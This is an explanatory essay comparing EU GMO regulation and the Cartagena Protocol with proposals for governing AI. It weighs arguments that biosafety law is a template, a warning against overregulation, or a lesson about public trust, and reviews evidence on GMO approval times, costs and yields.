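# GMO regulation and the Cartagena Protocol as a model or warning for AI governance

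## How the EU and the Cartagena Protocol regulate genetically modified organisms

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is one whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. Most GMOs in commerce are crops, chiefly soybean, maize, cotton and rapeseed, with added genes that let them survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. The European Union (EU) has required official approval to release or sell a GMO since the early 1990s, before farmers grew such crops on a large scale. In 2000 governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty in force since 2003 that gives states a right to refuse imports of living GMOs.

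In debates over rules for artificial intelligence (AI), some people treat this history as a template for precaution, some as a warning against overregulation, and others as a lesson about how a technology loses public trust. All of them assume that certain results followed the GMO rules, that the rules caused those results, and that AI is similar enough for the lesson to apply. Checking these assumptions takes some knowledge of what the rules require and how they developed.

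### Weak and strong precaution

Both the EU and the Protocol invoke the precautionary principle, a phrase that covers two different ideas. Under the weak form, which appears in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to postpone measures against it, but a government may still decide not to act. Under the strong form, whoever wants to introduce a product must first show that it is safe, so inconclusive evidence always counts against the developer.

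EU law contains both weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle. The general food law of 2002 has the weak form. Where an assessment finds possible harm but uncertainty persists, authorities may take provisional measures, which must be proportionate and open to review. The GMO laws go further by placing the burden of proof on the company. Under Regulation 1829/2003, on genetically modified (GM) food and feed, regulators can authorise a product only if the applicant has demonstrated that it has no adverse effects on health or the environment. Nobody can prove the absence of all risk, so in practice the applicant must satisfy a risk assessor.

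The Protocol contains only the weak form of precaution. Article 1 ties the treaty's objective to Principle 15 (Centre for International Law, *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity*, 2000), and Article 10.6 allows but does not require an importing state to act under uncertainty. Article 15 does let that state make the exporter carry out and pay for the risk assessment. A country that wants strong precaution can therefore write it into its own law and still comply with the treaty.

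### One maize in the EU system

Suppose a seed company wants to sell an insect-resistant GM maize in the EU, as both grain and seed. It applies through a national authority, submitting data on the inserted DNA, feeding studies, a method for detecting the maize in food and a plan for monitoring it after approval. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, then reviews the application. Its experts compare the maize with a close unmodified relative to check for new toxins or allergens and altered nutrition. Because farmers would grow this maize, they also assess whether it could harm insects other than the pest. The law gives EFSA six months, but this period pauses whenever it asks for more data.

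EFSA only advises. The European Commission, the EU's executive, turns EFSA's opinion into a draft decision and submits it to a committee of the member states. The committee needs a qualified majority to approve or reject the draft, meaning 55 percent of the states with 65 percent of the population. If there is no qualified majority either way, an appeal committee votes, and if that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission may adopt the draft itself. In a 2015 review, the Commission acknowledged that it had been authorising GM food and feed without the support of a qualified majority ever since the 2003 law took effect. A government could oppose a product or abstain, knowing that the Commission would probably approve it.

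The Commission has been much less willing to take that last step for planting. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 to have its insect-resistant maize 1507 grown in the EU. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 the EU's General Court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. In early 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize, too few to reject it under the weighted voting of the time. A vote in 2017 also ended in deadlock.

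If the company in the example gets its authorisation, it must apply to renew it every ten years. Food made from the maize needs a GMO label even when processing has removed every trace of the altered DNA, as with refined oil. Accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent of an ingredient are exempt, and so are meat and milk from animals that ate the maize. A companion law, Regulation 1830/2003, requires each seller in the chain to tell the next buyer in writing that the goods are GM and to keep the record for five years. These records make the labelling rule enforceable for refined oil, because laboratory tests cannot show that the oil came from GM maize.

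Even then, farmers in much of the EU could not plant the seed. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban the cultivation of an authorised GMO on their territory for reasons such as land use, farm policy or socio-economic effects. They need no new evidence of risk, and their reasons must not contradict EFSA's environmental assessment. Seventeen states used this option for their whole territory in the first year. The opt-out covers only planting, so they must still allow the grain to be imported and sold.

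The EU's rules were originally looser. Directive 90/220, adopted in 1990, required consent before release, but it set no general expiry date for consents and had no system for tracing products through the food chain. Some GM crops were approved under it. Approvals stopped in late 1998 amid consumer protests, and in June 1999 a group of governments declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed this moratorium. Directive 2001/18 replaced the old directive and introduced time-limited consents and compulsory monitoring, and the two 2003 regulations added the central procedure and the tracing rules. Approvals resumed in May 2004. The longest freeze therefore began under the older, looser law and ended under the stricter rules, which matters for any claim about what the rules caused.

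### One seed shipment under the Protocol

The Protocol applies to living modified organisms (LMOs), which it defines as living organisms with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. A GM maize kernel that can germinate is an LMO, but flour milled from it is not. Under the treaty's central procedure, called advance informed agreement, an importing state must consent before the first shipment of an LMO meant for release into its environment.

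If a Brazilian company wants to send GM maize seed to Kenya for planting, Article 8 of the Cartagena Protocol, to which both countries are parties, requires Brazil to notify the Kenyan authority in writing before the first shipment, or to require the exporter to do so. Kenya then has 90 days to acknowledge the notification, state whether it looks complete, and choose between its own national procedure, which must be consistent with the treaty, and the one in Article 10. If it chooses Article 10, it must also tell the exporter within those 90 days whether the seed must wait for written consent. If so, Kenya has 270 days from receiving the notification to approve the import, with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information, or extend the period. Time spent waiting for that information does not count toward the 270 days. Kenya must give reasons for any decision other than unconditional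 approval.

Under Articles 9.4 and 10.5, silence does not count as consent at either stage. This may be the most valuable part of the treaty for a small biosafety office, because an authority with no staff to read the dossier is still protected, and the exporter bears the delay. The 270 days are a deadline for replying more than for deciding, since Article 10.3 allows an extension of any length as long as it is "a defined period of time".

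Article 10.6 applies when Kenya has assessed the seed but the scientific evidence is too limited to establish the extent of possible harm to biodiversity, taking human health into account as well. Kenya may still act to avoid or minimise that harm, including by refusing the seed. This power is broad, but a state cannot rely on merely declaring that it is uncertain, because Article 10.1 ties each decision to a risk assessment, which Article 15 requires to be scientifically sound. Kenya may also reopen an approval at any time in light of new scientific information, and the exporter may ask it to reconsider a refusal when circumstances or evidence have changed.

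Most of the trade in LMOs never goes through this procedure. GM soybean and maize are traded mainly as animal feed and food, and Article 11 sets a lighter procedure for such commodities. A country that approves a crop for its own market must inform the other parties within 15 days through the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online exchange where governments also post their biosafety laws, decisions and summaries of risk assessments. It is then up to each importing state to act under its own law. A developing country without such a law can declare that it will decide within 270 days on the basis of a risk assessment. Failure to announce a decision implies neither consent nor refusal. Article 11.8 repeats the uncertainty clause. The treaty also requires shipping documents to state that a cargo "may contain" LMOs.

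Article 26 of the Cartagena Protocol allows states to take socio-economic considerations into account, but only those that arise from an LMO's impact on biodiversity, with particular regard to indigenous and local communities. A general wish to shield farmers from competition does not qualify. States must also act consistently with their other international obligations. The negotiators could not agree on liability in 2000 and left it to later talks, which produced the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol of 2010, in force since 2018. It obliges states to require whoever controls an LMO to respond to significant damage to biodiversity, for instance by containing or repairing it. National law still largely governs compensation claims.

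The negotiators also left open how the Protocol fits with trade law. The preamble states in one recital that the Protocol does not change existing rights and obligations, which an exporting country can cite, and in the next that it is not subordinate to other agreements, which an importing country can cite.

The Protocol has more than 170 parties, including Brazil, China, India and the EU, but several of the largest exporters of GM crops have not joined. The United States cannot join because it never ratified the parent Convention on Biological Diversity. Canada and Argentina signed the Protocol without ratifying it, and Australia did not sign. Their absence weakens the treaty only to a limited extent, because an American exporter still has to comply with the law of the country that receives the cargo, and Article 24 requires parties to keep their trade with non-parties consistent with the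 treaty's objective. Non-parties do, however, escape the duty to notify and to share information. The parties still meet regularly. Their latest meeting, in Yerevan, closed on 31 October 2026, and the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists the risk assessment of LMOs and synthetic biology among the subjects of the conference's decisions.

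### Method or product

Any such system needs a trigger, a test for which things it covers. A process trigger depends on how the plant was made, while a product trigger depends on the plant's own properties and risks. The EU chose a process trigger. It defines a GMO by the technique used to make it, so maize bred by crossing does not go through the procedure above even if it has the same new trait. The Protocol's definition combines the two, since an LMO must come from modern biotechnology and have a novel combination of genetic material.

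The United States took the opposite approach. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, on the premise that the new techniques posed no special kind of risk and that existing laws could cover their products. Congress passed no GMO statute. The Department of Agriculture reviews a GM plant as a possible plant pest, the Environmental Protection Agency reviews any pesticide the plant produces, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the food. In practice, however, regulation still depended partly on how a crop was made. For decades the Department of Agriculture claimed authority over most GM crops because their developers had used DNA from a plant pest, usually a soil bacterium that carries genes into plant cells. In 2016 the department concluded that its rules did not cover a non-browning mushroom that a researcher had produced by gene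 editing, without any pest DNA.

Gene editing was harder for the EU to regulate. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations throughout the genome, and kept the useful plants. Directive 2001/18 counts these plants as GMOs but exempts them from its rules on the ground that the methods have a long safety record. Newer tools such as CRISPR cause mutations at a chosen place in the genome. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups went to court over whether the exemption also covered plants made with the newer methods. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001, so a gene-edited plant needed the full authorisation even if it had far fewer mutations than an exempt one.

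Many plant scientists thought the ruling was absurd, and it is if you judge by the product. The court reasoned that legislators had exempted the old methods because people had used them for decades without trouble, while the new ones had no such record and could produce altered varieties far faster. This precautionary argument is coherent, but it weakens with every year that the new methods are used without trouble.

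The rule was also hard to enforce. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges that no laboratory can tell an edited plant from a conventional one when their DNA is identical. Inspectors can generally identify a transgenic plant, which carries genes from a species it cannot cross with, by finding the foreign sequence. Many edited plants have no distinguishing sequence, so the rule depends on honest paperwork from every exporter, including those in countries that do not record the breeding method.

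### The 2026 regulation on new genomic techniques

The EU took eight years to change the law. The member states' governments asked the Commission for a study in 2019. The study concluded in 2021 that the GMO laws were not fit for edited plants, and the Commission proposed a new regulation in July 2023. Parliament approved the final text without amendments on 17 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 June and entered into force on 16 July, but the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* gives 17 July 2028 as the date from which it applies. Edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules until then, according to the Commission's page about the reform.

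"New genomic techniques" (NGTs) is the EU's term for gene editing and related methods. The regulation covers only plants changed by targeted mutagenesis, which alters DNA at chosen places, or cisgenesis, which inserts genetic material that breeders could also have introduced by crossing. It sorts these plants into two categories.

Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must stay within limits on the size and number of its modifications, though a deletion may be of any length. The developer submits the evidence, and EFSA and then the Commission have 30 working days each to confirm that the plant qualifies. Before a field trial, a national authority does this instead. The check does not include a risk assessment. Once a plant passes, GMO law no longer applies to it, and food made from it does not need a GMO label.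 The seed must still carry an "NGT-1" label, and the plant must be listed in a public database that includes patent information. It is also banned from organic farming, with an allowance for accidental traces.

All other NGT plants fall into category 2 and stay under GMO law, including its labelling and tracing requirements and the right of member states to ban cultivation. The regulation eases some requirements for these plants. The data required will vary with the plant, authorities may waive environmental monitoring, and an authorisation will normally become permanent at its first renewal. The rules for transgenic crops, such as the insect-resistant maize, do not change. Edited animals, fungi and microorganisms also remain under the existing rules, because the European Parliament and Council considered the available knowledge about them more limited.

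The EU's new rules on genomic techniques for plants still depend partly on the breeding method, although the EU Agri-Food Platform's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques for plants* (2026) describes the reform as a move to assessing plants by their final genetic characteristics instead. The method determines who has to apply, and a list of traits then determines some of the outcomes. A tomato edited to remove a stretch of its own DNA can enter category 1, but one edited to tolerate a herbicide cannot, however small the edit. Legislators excluded herbicide-tolerant plants because careless use of them leads to resistant weeds or heavier spraying, which they concede can happen "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet a herbicide-tolerant plant from conventional breeding remains outside GMO law.

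The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the new rules as a way to get hardier, higher-yielding plants that need less pesticide. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, a review by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, lists the excluded traits, the organic ban and the lack of any route for farm animals and microorganisms among the reform's limitations. Opponents of deregulation, by contrast, object to a loss of protection. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accuses Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders. Shoppers will lose information, because seed will be labelled as edited but food made from the crop, such as bread, will not have to be.

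A more technical objection concerns the word "equivalent". In *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, Robinson and Antoniou (2026) call the criteria "exceptionally loose" and argue that the number and size of the intended edits reveal little about other changes in the cell. Editing can cause large unplanned deletions and rearrangements, which standard sequencing often misses. Robinson and Antoniou want developers to sequence the whole genome with methods that detect such changes and to compare the plant's gene activity, proteins and metabolites with those of its unedited parent. Radiation breeding also causes unplanned changes throughout a genome, but EU law doesn't require these tests for its products, so their proposal would hold edited plants to a higher standard than the conventional ones they are supposed to match. Whether that is unfair or prudent depends on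 how much weight one gives to the older methods' track record, which was also the deciding issue in the court's 2018 ruling. The Commission plans to settle the data requirements for category 1 in early 2028.

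## The arguments for copying these rules in AI and for avoiding them

The debate over gene-edited plants is about how much proof to require before letting people use a new method freely. People disagree about AI in much the same way, and some cite GMO law as evidence.

### GMO law as a template

The argument for copying the rules goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI systems could do serious harm that nobody could reverse.
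2. Where that is so, the developer should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it.
3. A state should be able to refuse a system built elsewhere, since its own people would bear the harm.
4. GMO law has working tools for these purposes, so AI law should borrow them.

Explicit proposals to copy the Cartagena Protocol for AI appear to be rare. Many people accept the first two premises without considering GMOs, and a general call for precaution doesn't amount to a proposal to copy biosafety law. The closest proposal is in Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, which argues that Australia's future AI law, especially for health care, should take less from the EU's AI Act and more from a national statute, Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000.

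The Australian act prohibits all dealings with GMOs, from making one in a laboratory to selling it, unless they fall into a permitted class. An independent regulator assesses the risks, invites public comment on licence applications and does not consider economic benefit. By contrast, Yusoff writes, the EU AI Act aims to promote AI as well as protect people, applies mainly when a product is about to reach the market, and leaves much of the risk assessment to the company. Yusoff worries that this lets hazards through. A note-taking tool for doctors could count as minimal risk, yet if it adds a false symptom to a patient's record, the error may change the treatment.

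Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, propose a framework convention on AI, a treaty that sets broad duties and leaves the details to later protocols. The Cartagena Protocol is a protocol of this kind under the Convention on Biological Diversity, but they cite it as an example of delay because it took effect ten years after the convention did. To avoid such a delay, they would put firm obligations in the AI convention itself wherever states already agree, and require states to negotiate a list of protocols. They also suggest that states could make access to their markets depend on meeting standards for managing AI risk, which is fairly close to an import control.

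ETC Group and Testbiotech, two organisations critical of genetic engineering, want biosafety rules to keep up with organisms designed using AI. ETC Group's *Black Box Biotech* discusses what such organisms mean for the Convention on Biological Diversity. Testbiotech, according to GMWatch, warns that people could use AI to create new gene combinations and release many engineered organisms within a short time. One can support the two groups' demand and still reject any licence for AI models.

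### What advance informed agreement would require of an AI model

Several tools of GMO law could in principle carry over to AI. Licensing would require developers to get a public authority's approval before release, or even before training if the law used a process trigger. A register like the Biosafety Clearing-House would hold each government's approvals, refusals and test summaries, so that countries without their own evaluators could read the work of those that have them. Liability rules modeled on the 2010 Supplementary Protocol would require whoever controls a model to contain and repair the damage it does.

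Consent before import is harder to apply to AI. Suppose a treaty copied the procedure of the *Cartagena Protocol* (2000), and a French company wanted to offer customers in Kenya a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The company would have to notify a Kenyan authority before the first customer got access. A notice for seed describes the organism, its intended use and the known risks. A notice for a model might give the exact version, the results of tests for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks, the safeguards, and any refusal elsewhere. The Protocol's deadlines, its rule that silence is not consent and its duty to give reasons could apply unchanged. Kenya would post its decision in the register, and it could reopen an approval if, say, researchers found a way around the safeguards.

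The translation works so far, but a seed shipment has a date and a port, and a model's "first shipment" is harder to identify. It might be the day a Kenyan firm signs up for the service, or the day the developer puts the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) online for anyone to download. Once the weights are online, a refusal by Kenya has little effect. To prevent that, the treaty would have to let each country veto publication everywhere, and few exporting states seem likely to sign it.

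The Protocol also requires consent only before the first shipment of an organism, which makes sense because a maize variety changes little from year to year. AI companies revise their models constantly, so an AI treaty would have to define how much change makes a new model. The 270 days that the Protocol allows for a decision would also be a long time for AI. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution who opposes such rules, says in the Cato Institute's *AI*, a 2026 podcast, that an expensive new model has "a half-life of about six months". A review that took the full 270 days could therefore outlast the product. The Protocol's exemption for contained use, such as work in a closed laboratory, would transfer more easily because a Kenyan institute could test the model on isolated computers without going through the procedure.

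### Objections to the template

Cochrane argues against the basic case for precaution in the conclusion of his essay on AI and democracy, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*. He says that if the consequences of AI are complex and unforeseen, then governments cannot foresee them either and should not try to manage them. This is a fair objection to officials who want to plan the social effects of a technology. But a licensing authority has the smaller task of deciding whether one system, tested in certain ways, is safe enough to release. It might manage that without knowing how AI will affect employment or democracy.

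Requiring every AI developer to prove safety could create too much work for a regulator. Since 2001 the Australian gene regulator has assessed 944 applications in its two main licensing streams. Australia has about 650 AI companies, many with more than one product, and foreign companies sell there too. Yusoff concedes that the gene technology model would probably curb innovation and uptake, but accepts this where health is at stake. Australia limits the workload for GMOs by not requiring a licence for most work. Nearly 15,000 low-risk dealings have gone through a lighter procedure, and 231 biosafety committees inside universities and other institutions do much of the supervision. Hospitals could set up similar committees for AI, which seems a decent solution there. Such a committee would be less reassuring at a frontier developer, because it would be judging its own employer's most valuable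 product.

Governments could easily abuse a right to refuse foreign models. Cochrane expects a regulator with power over a chatbot to start by asking it about Tiananmen Square or the 2020 American election, and to block the answers it dislikes. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring refusals to rest on a scientific risk assessment, as the Protocol does. A government determined to censor can already do so without a treaty, but a treaty would give its censorship some respectability.

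Finally, regulatory tools that work for seeds may not work for software. Villalobos and Maas complain that many proposals for AI institutions rest on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies". The best reply is to borrow rules individually. A register of test results, for example, is cheap and would be useful even if requiring consent for imports proved unworkable.

### GMO law as a warning

Opponents of early regulation read the same history the other way:

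1. While a technology is new, nobody knows which of its possible harms are real.
2. Rules written at that stage target the technique instead of harmful uses.
3. Such rules keep useful products from people.
4. They are hard to repeal, even when the feared harm does not appear.
5. So governments should wait for experience with AI and then regulate particular uses of it.

Cochrane's essay "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax" makes this argument bluntly. Its thesis, as quoted in Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*, is that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy." In a passage that Sooran reproduces in *Cochrane's Law*, Cochrane writes that Europe has "essentially banned" GM foods out of vague fears, and that such bans are spreading to poorer countries, where they block rice enriched with vitamin A. The same passage also mentions nuclear power, fracking, stem cells and the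 Chinese fleet that the emperors grounded in the 1400s. "Banned" is too strong, because the EU authorises GM food and feed, though planting has nearly disappeared there. But he needs only the weaker claim that Europe lost something because of fear.

*Can AI regulators learn from the life sciences?* (2021), by the law firm Bristows, presents the EU's GMO directives as an example of rules that came too early. The directives guarded against theoretical dangers of one laboratory technique, and ended up imposing heavy paperwork on precisely edited organisms while exempting those randomly mutated with radiation. Bristows did not oppose an AI law, however. It thought the Commission had learnt from the GMO experience, because its first draft of the AI Act followed ordinary product safety law and let companies try out systems under supervision.

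Other critics of precaution rely less on the GMO case. Bronwyn Howell, a researcher on technology regulation, begins with the precautionary principle in her interview with Pethokoukis in *Regulating AI*. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone shows a serious harm. This objection applies to precaution in general, so it would hold even if the GMO rules turned out to have worked well.

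In *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz, 2025), Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics, makes the most careful case for regulating how a technology is used. She distinguishes hazards from risks. A hazard is something that can go wrong, such as an edit that changes the wrong gene. Risk also depends on how likely the hazard is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be, so the same error matters much more in a person who will carry it for life than in a familiar substance that stays in the laboratory. American regulators therefore ask what someone is making. A new drug needs approval before sale, while a food much like existing ones can go on the market, and regulators step in later if a problem arises.

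Charo does not discuss AI, but Daniel Kluttz, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, draws the parallel in the same programme. He thinks oversight should depend on who uses an AI system and for what, because one system can serve many purposes. Microsoft sells general-purpose AI and could benefit from such a rule, which might move some of the regulatory burden from a model's maker to its customers.

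### Objections to the warning

The advice to wait is sound only if society can recover from the first accident. Cochrane writes that "there has always been time to learn" and gives aviation as an example. A safety regulator in 1910, he argues, could not have written the rules for a modern airliner without destroying air travel. Early crashes killed few people at a time, so the industry could learn from them. But Cochrane also believes that COVID-19 almost certainly came from an engineered virus, which many scientists dispute, and says that research of that kind was what needed regulating. If he is right, governments that waited to learn from experience had to learn from a pandemic. He would presumably reply that nobody can regulate every conceivable danger in advance, and he does rank war and pandemics well above the "vague dangers" of AI. So the disagreement is largely about how likely an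 AI catastrophe is, which the history of GMOs can't settle.

Early rules probably don't have to target the technique, either. The American framework relied on existing product laws and came four years before the EU's first directive on releasing GMOs, so Europe had a choice when it adopted a process trigger, which regulates products according to the technique used to make them. Defenders of the warning can answer that the American system also came to regulate partly by technique, through its rule on plant-pest DNA. Yusoff would add that a process trigger is useful because it catches products with no history of safe use and applies during research. Charo admits that regulating by use also leaves gaps. For example, two American agencies took a while to agree on which of them was responsible for mosquitoes edited not to spread dengue. With a general-purpose AI model, responsibility could be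 unclear among many more agencies.

How much benefit the GMO rules blocked is an empirical question, but the rules are not to blame for all of the benefit that was lost. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, under the EU's older and looser law, and other large chains followed. A critic of the rules might reply that regulation itself makes people suspicious. The Sentience Institute's case study of public resistance to GM food found that consumers are more critical of GM food in places with compulsory labels. This may be because labels cause suspicion or because people who are already suspicious demand labels.

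There is good evidence that rules are hard to undo. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this year's reform the most radical change to EU GMO law in three decades, yet it does nothing for transgenic crops. Australia had more success in 2011, when it reclassified certain gene therapies so that many clinical trials needed only a biosafety committee's review, not a licence. Experts credit the change with attracting trials to the country. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats regulation as a kind of technology, with its own benefits and risks, which suggests that governments should revise rules as they learn. Cochrane would doubt that they will, because he argues that established companies use regulation to keep competitors out, and those companies have a strong reason to defend that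 advantage.

### GMO law as a lesson about trust

Someone who thinks the GMO rules were foolish may still want to know why Europeans demanded them. The argument from trust starts there:

1. European opinion turned sharply against GM food in the late 1990s.
2. Companies and governments could have prevented much of the backlash but failed to.
3. The strict rules followed from the backlash more than from new evidence of harm.
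4. AI could provoke a similar backlash, so people who want moderate rules should earn public trust early.

In the essay *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*, Grotto draws the parallel by describing GMOs in words that would fit AI just as well. Mostly American companies, building on research that the US government helped to fund, bring a long-awaited technology to market. Most scientists and officials think it is safe, but some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe, and the public has seen decades of science fiction about what happens when researchers overreach. On this description, experts can be confident in a technology that the public does not accept.

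Polls show that opposition to GMOs rose between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Opposition was already common in Greece and France in 1996, but approvals continued until 1998, and governments stopped them only after opposition had grown.

It is much less clear whether anyone could have prevented the rise in opposition. Mad cow disease became a public crisis in March 1996, GM crops arrived in Europe the same month, and Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in February 1997. Mad cow disease and cloning had no bearing on the safety of GM soybeans, but British officials had spent years telling people that beef was safe, so people now had less reason to trust their reassurances about other food. Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998, but opposition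 kept growing. The Sentience Institute suggests that GMO producers may have organised too slowly in the EU, but it also links greater awareness of the technology to more negative feelings about it, which suggests that information campaigns may not help. It found steadier support for medical biotechnology than for GM food, perhaps because people are more forgiving of a technology that benefits them, and early GM crops offered shoppers little beyond slightly lower costs.

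The public backlash was probably necessary for the strict rules, but it also needed allies in office and a political system that campaigners could influence at many points. Member states could ban crops that the EU had approved, and several did so in 1997, which gave campaigners many governments to lobby. Green parties sat in some of those governments. Protesters were often few, but they got wide press coverage, won over supermarkets and destroyed trial plots. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

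This precedent is encouraging for people who want to pause AI development, because small groups of protesters helped to stop approvals of a profitable technology within about three years, without a disaster to point to. Some of the same conditions seemed to exist for AI in 2023. In a YouGov poll that April, 69 percent of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, although fewer than one in 200 Americans called AI the most important political issue. Consumer pressure looked weaker than it had been with food, because AI companies were already losing money and gave many of their products away. Above all, no party in power wanted a pause. The comparison suggests that an American pause was possible but unlikely in the short run.

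## What GMO regulation has achieved and what it has cost

The three arguments about AI all make claims about what happened to GM crops under regulation. Outside Europe, the crops have spread widely. Farmers planted a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The United States and Brazil had about two-thirds of the total in 2024, according to AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024*. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes the crops, counts 44 countries that have grown them since 1996 and 29 more that only import them (*Global Status of Commercialized Biotech/GM Crops*, 2026). Critics see stagnation in the same record, since GM crops cover only about 4 percent of the world's farmland and nearly all of that is four species, according to *Global GMO acreage remains stagnant* from the French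 campaigning site Inf'OGM.

EU farmers grow a single GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, almost all of it in Spain, with a little in Portugal. It covered about 148,000 hectares in 2013, and the area has shrunk since. Yet farm animals in the EU eat large amounts of GM soybean. In 2015 the Commission put the EU's yearly need for soybean at about 36 million tonnes, of which EU farmers grew 1.4 million. Most of the rest came from countries where around nine-tenths of the soybean area was GM.

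### Approval times, costs and company size

The EU and the United States both take years to approve a genetically engineered crop. *Trends in approval times for genetically engineered crops in the United States* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2017) found that approvals up to 2015 took an average of 1,763 days in the EU, nearly five years. In the United States, the average was 1,321 days for crops that entered the process before 1998 and 2,467 days, almost seven years, for later ones.

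These figures don't show that the EU is faster, because they measure different periods. The American count starts when a developer asks to run its first field trial, while the EU count starts with the application to sell, often after the American trials are over. Without the field trials, the later American reviews took 889 days, about half the EU average. The EU average also leaves out the worst cases, such as the long wait to plant maize 1507, because it covers only crops that won approval, and 97 percent of applications were for import or processing. EFSA and its predecessors took 929 days on average for the scientific assessment, and politicians then took another 594.

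Most estimates of approval costs come from the companies that pay them. In 2007 Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated that getting one insect-resistant maize approved in the main producing and importing markets cost $7.1 million to $15.4 million in compliance. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall, working for the trade association CropLife International, estimated that bringing a new GM trait to market cost $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory tests and registration. Even by the industry's own figures, regulation was about a quarter of the cost, and neither estimate shows how much of it the EU adds.

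Sums like these matter little to a company that sells seed on several continents, but they can stop a university project. In *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth argue that the burden falls mainly on public researchers and smaller firms. That is plausible, and a few companies do dominate the seed trade. But large firms also benefited from patents, mergers and selling a weedkiller together with a crop that tolerates it, and the American seed market is highly concentrated despite lighter rules.

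Argentina is a better test, because it gave many gene-edited products a quicker and cheaper route than GM crops. Whelan and colleagues found in 2020 that most of the developers using this route were local firms and public institutes, whereas multinationals had dominated GM approvals. But gene editing is also a cheaper technique, so the rules alone don't explain the difference.

### What the bans cost in harvests

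Any estimate of lost benefits starts from the gains on farms that grow GM crops. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) pooled 147 studies of GM soybean, maize and cotton based on farm surveys or field trials. On average, the crops reduced pesticide use by 37 percent and raised yields by 22 percent and profits by 68 percent. These averages may overstate the benefits of the technology, since the first farmers to adopt a new seed are often the better farmers. *Impact of genetically engineered maize on agronomic, environmental and toxicological traits* (Pellegrino, Bedini and colleagues, 2018) found a smaller yield gain for maize, 10.1 percent against 18.1 percent in Klümper and Qaim's data. Pellegrino and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because they left out book chapters and unpublished reports.

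The reduction in pesticide use is even smaller when measured in total kilograms worldwide. In *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*, Brookes (2026) estimates a reduction of 6.5 percent over the whole period, about half of it from insect-resistant cotton. Brookes works for PG Economics, a consultancy that has taken seed-industry money for earlier studies of this kind, so the low estimate is unlikely to reflect hostility to GM crops.

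*National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2023) finds that yields of the GM crops rose by about 40 percent in the ten years after approval, using data on 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. The paper uses national yields to avoid comparing good farmers with bad ones. It compares crops that have GM versions with crops such as wheat that farmers grow only in conventional form, years before approval with years after, and countries that approved GM crops with countries that did not. Combining these comparisons removes the effect of any drought or subsidy that affects all of a country's crops equally.

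Yield gains vary widely around the average. In a country with the income and climate of the United States, only cotton yields rose detectably. American farmers still plant GM maize and soybean because the seeds make weeds and pests cheaper to control. The estimated yield gain for maize is 64 percent in a warm, poor country like India, where pests do more damage and farmers have fewer ways to control them.

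From these results, Hansen and Wingender calculate that GM crops added $39 billion to the value of world farm output in 2019, and would have added another $69 billion if every country had lifted its bans ten years earlier. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that the world has had only a third of the benefit. The claim needs some care because Hansen and Wingender value the extra harvest at existing prices, although a much larger maize crop would push prices down, and do not subtract the higher cost of GM seed. They also treat the lack of an approval as a ban, and extrapolate to Africa from the fairly few countries that have approved these crops.

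A newer model does let prices adjust. *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares a world without GM crops to one where every country allows them. In its preliminary results, with GM crops allowed everywhere, crop prices are 1.3 percent lower and people consume 0.3 percent more farm produce. The model leaves out animal feed, which is a serious gap for maize and soybean, and the team has yet to simulate the actual bans. Still, it suggests that large gains on farms lead to only small gains for consumers.

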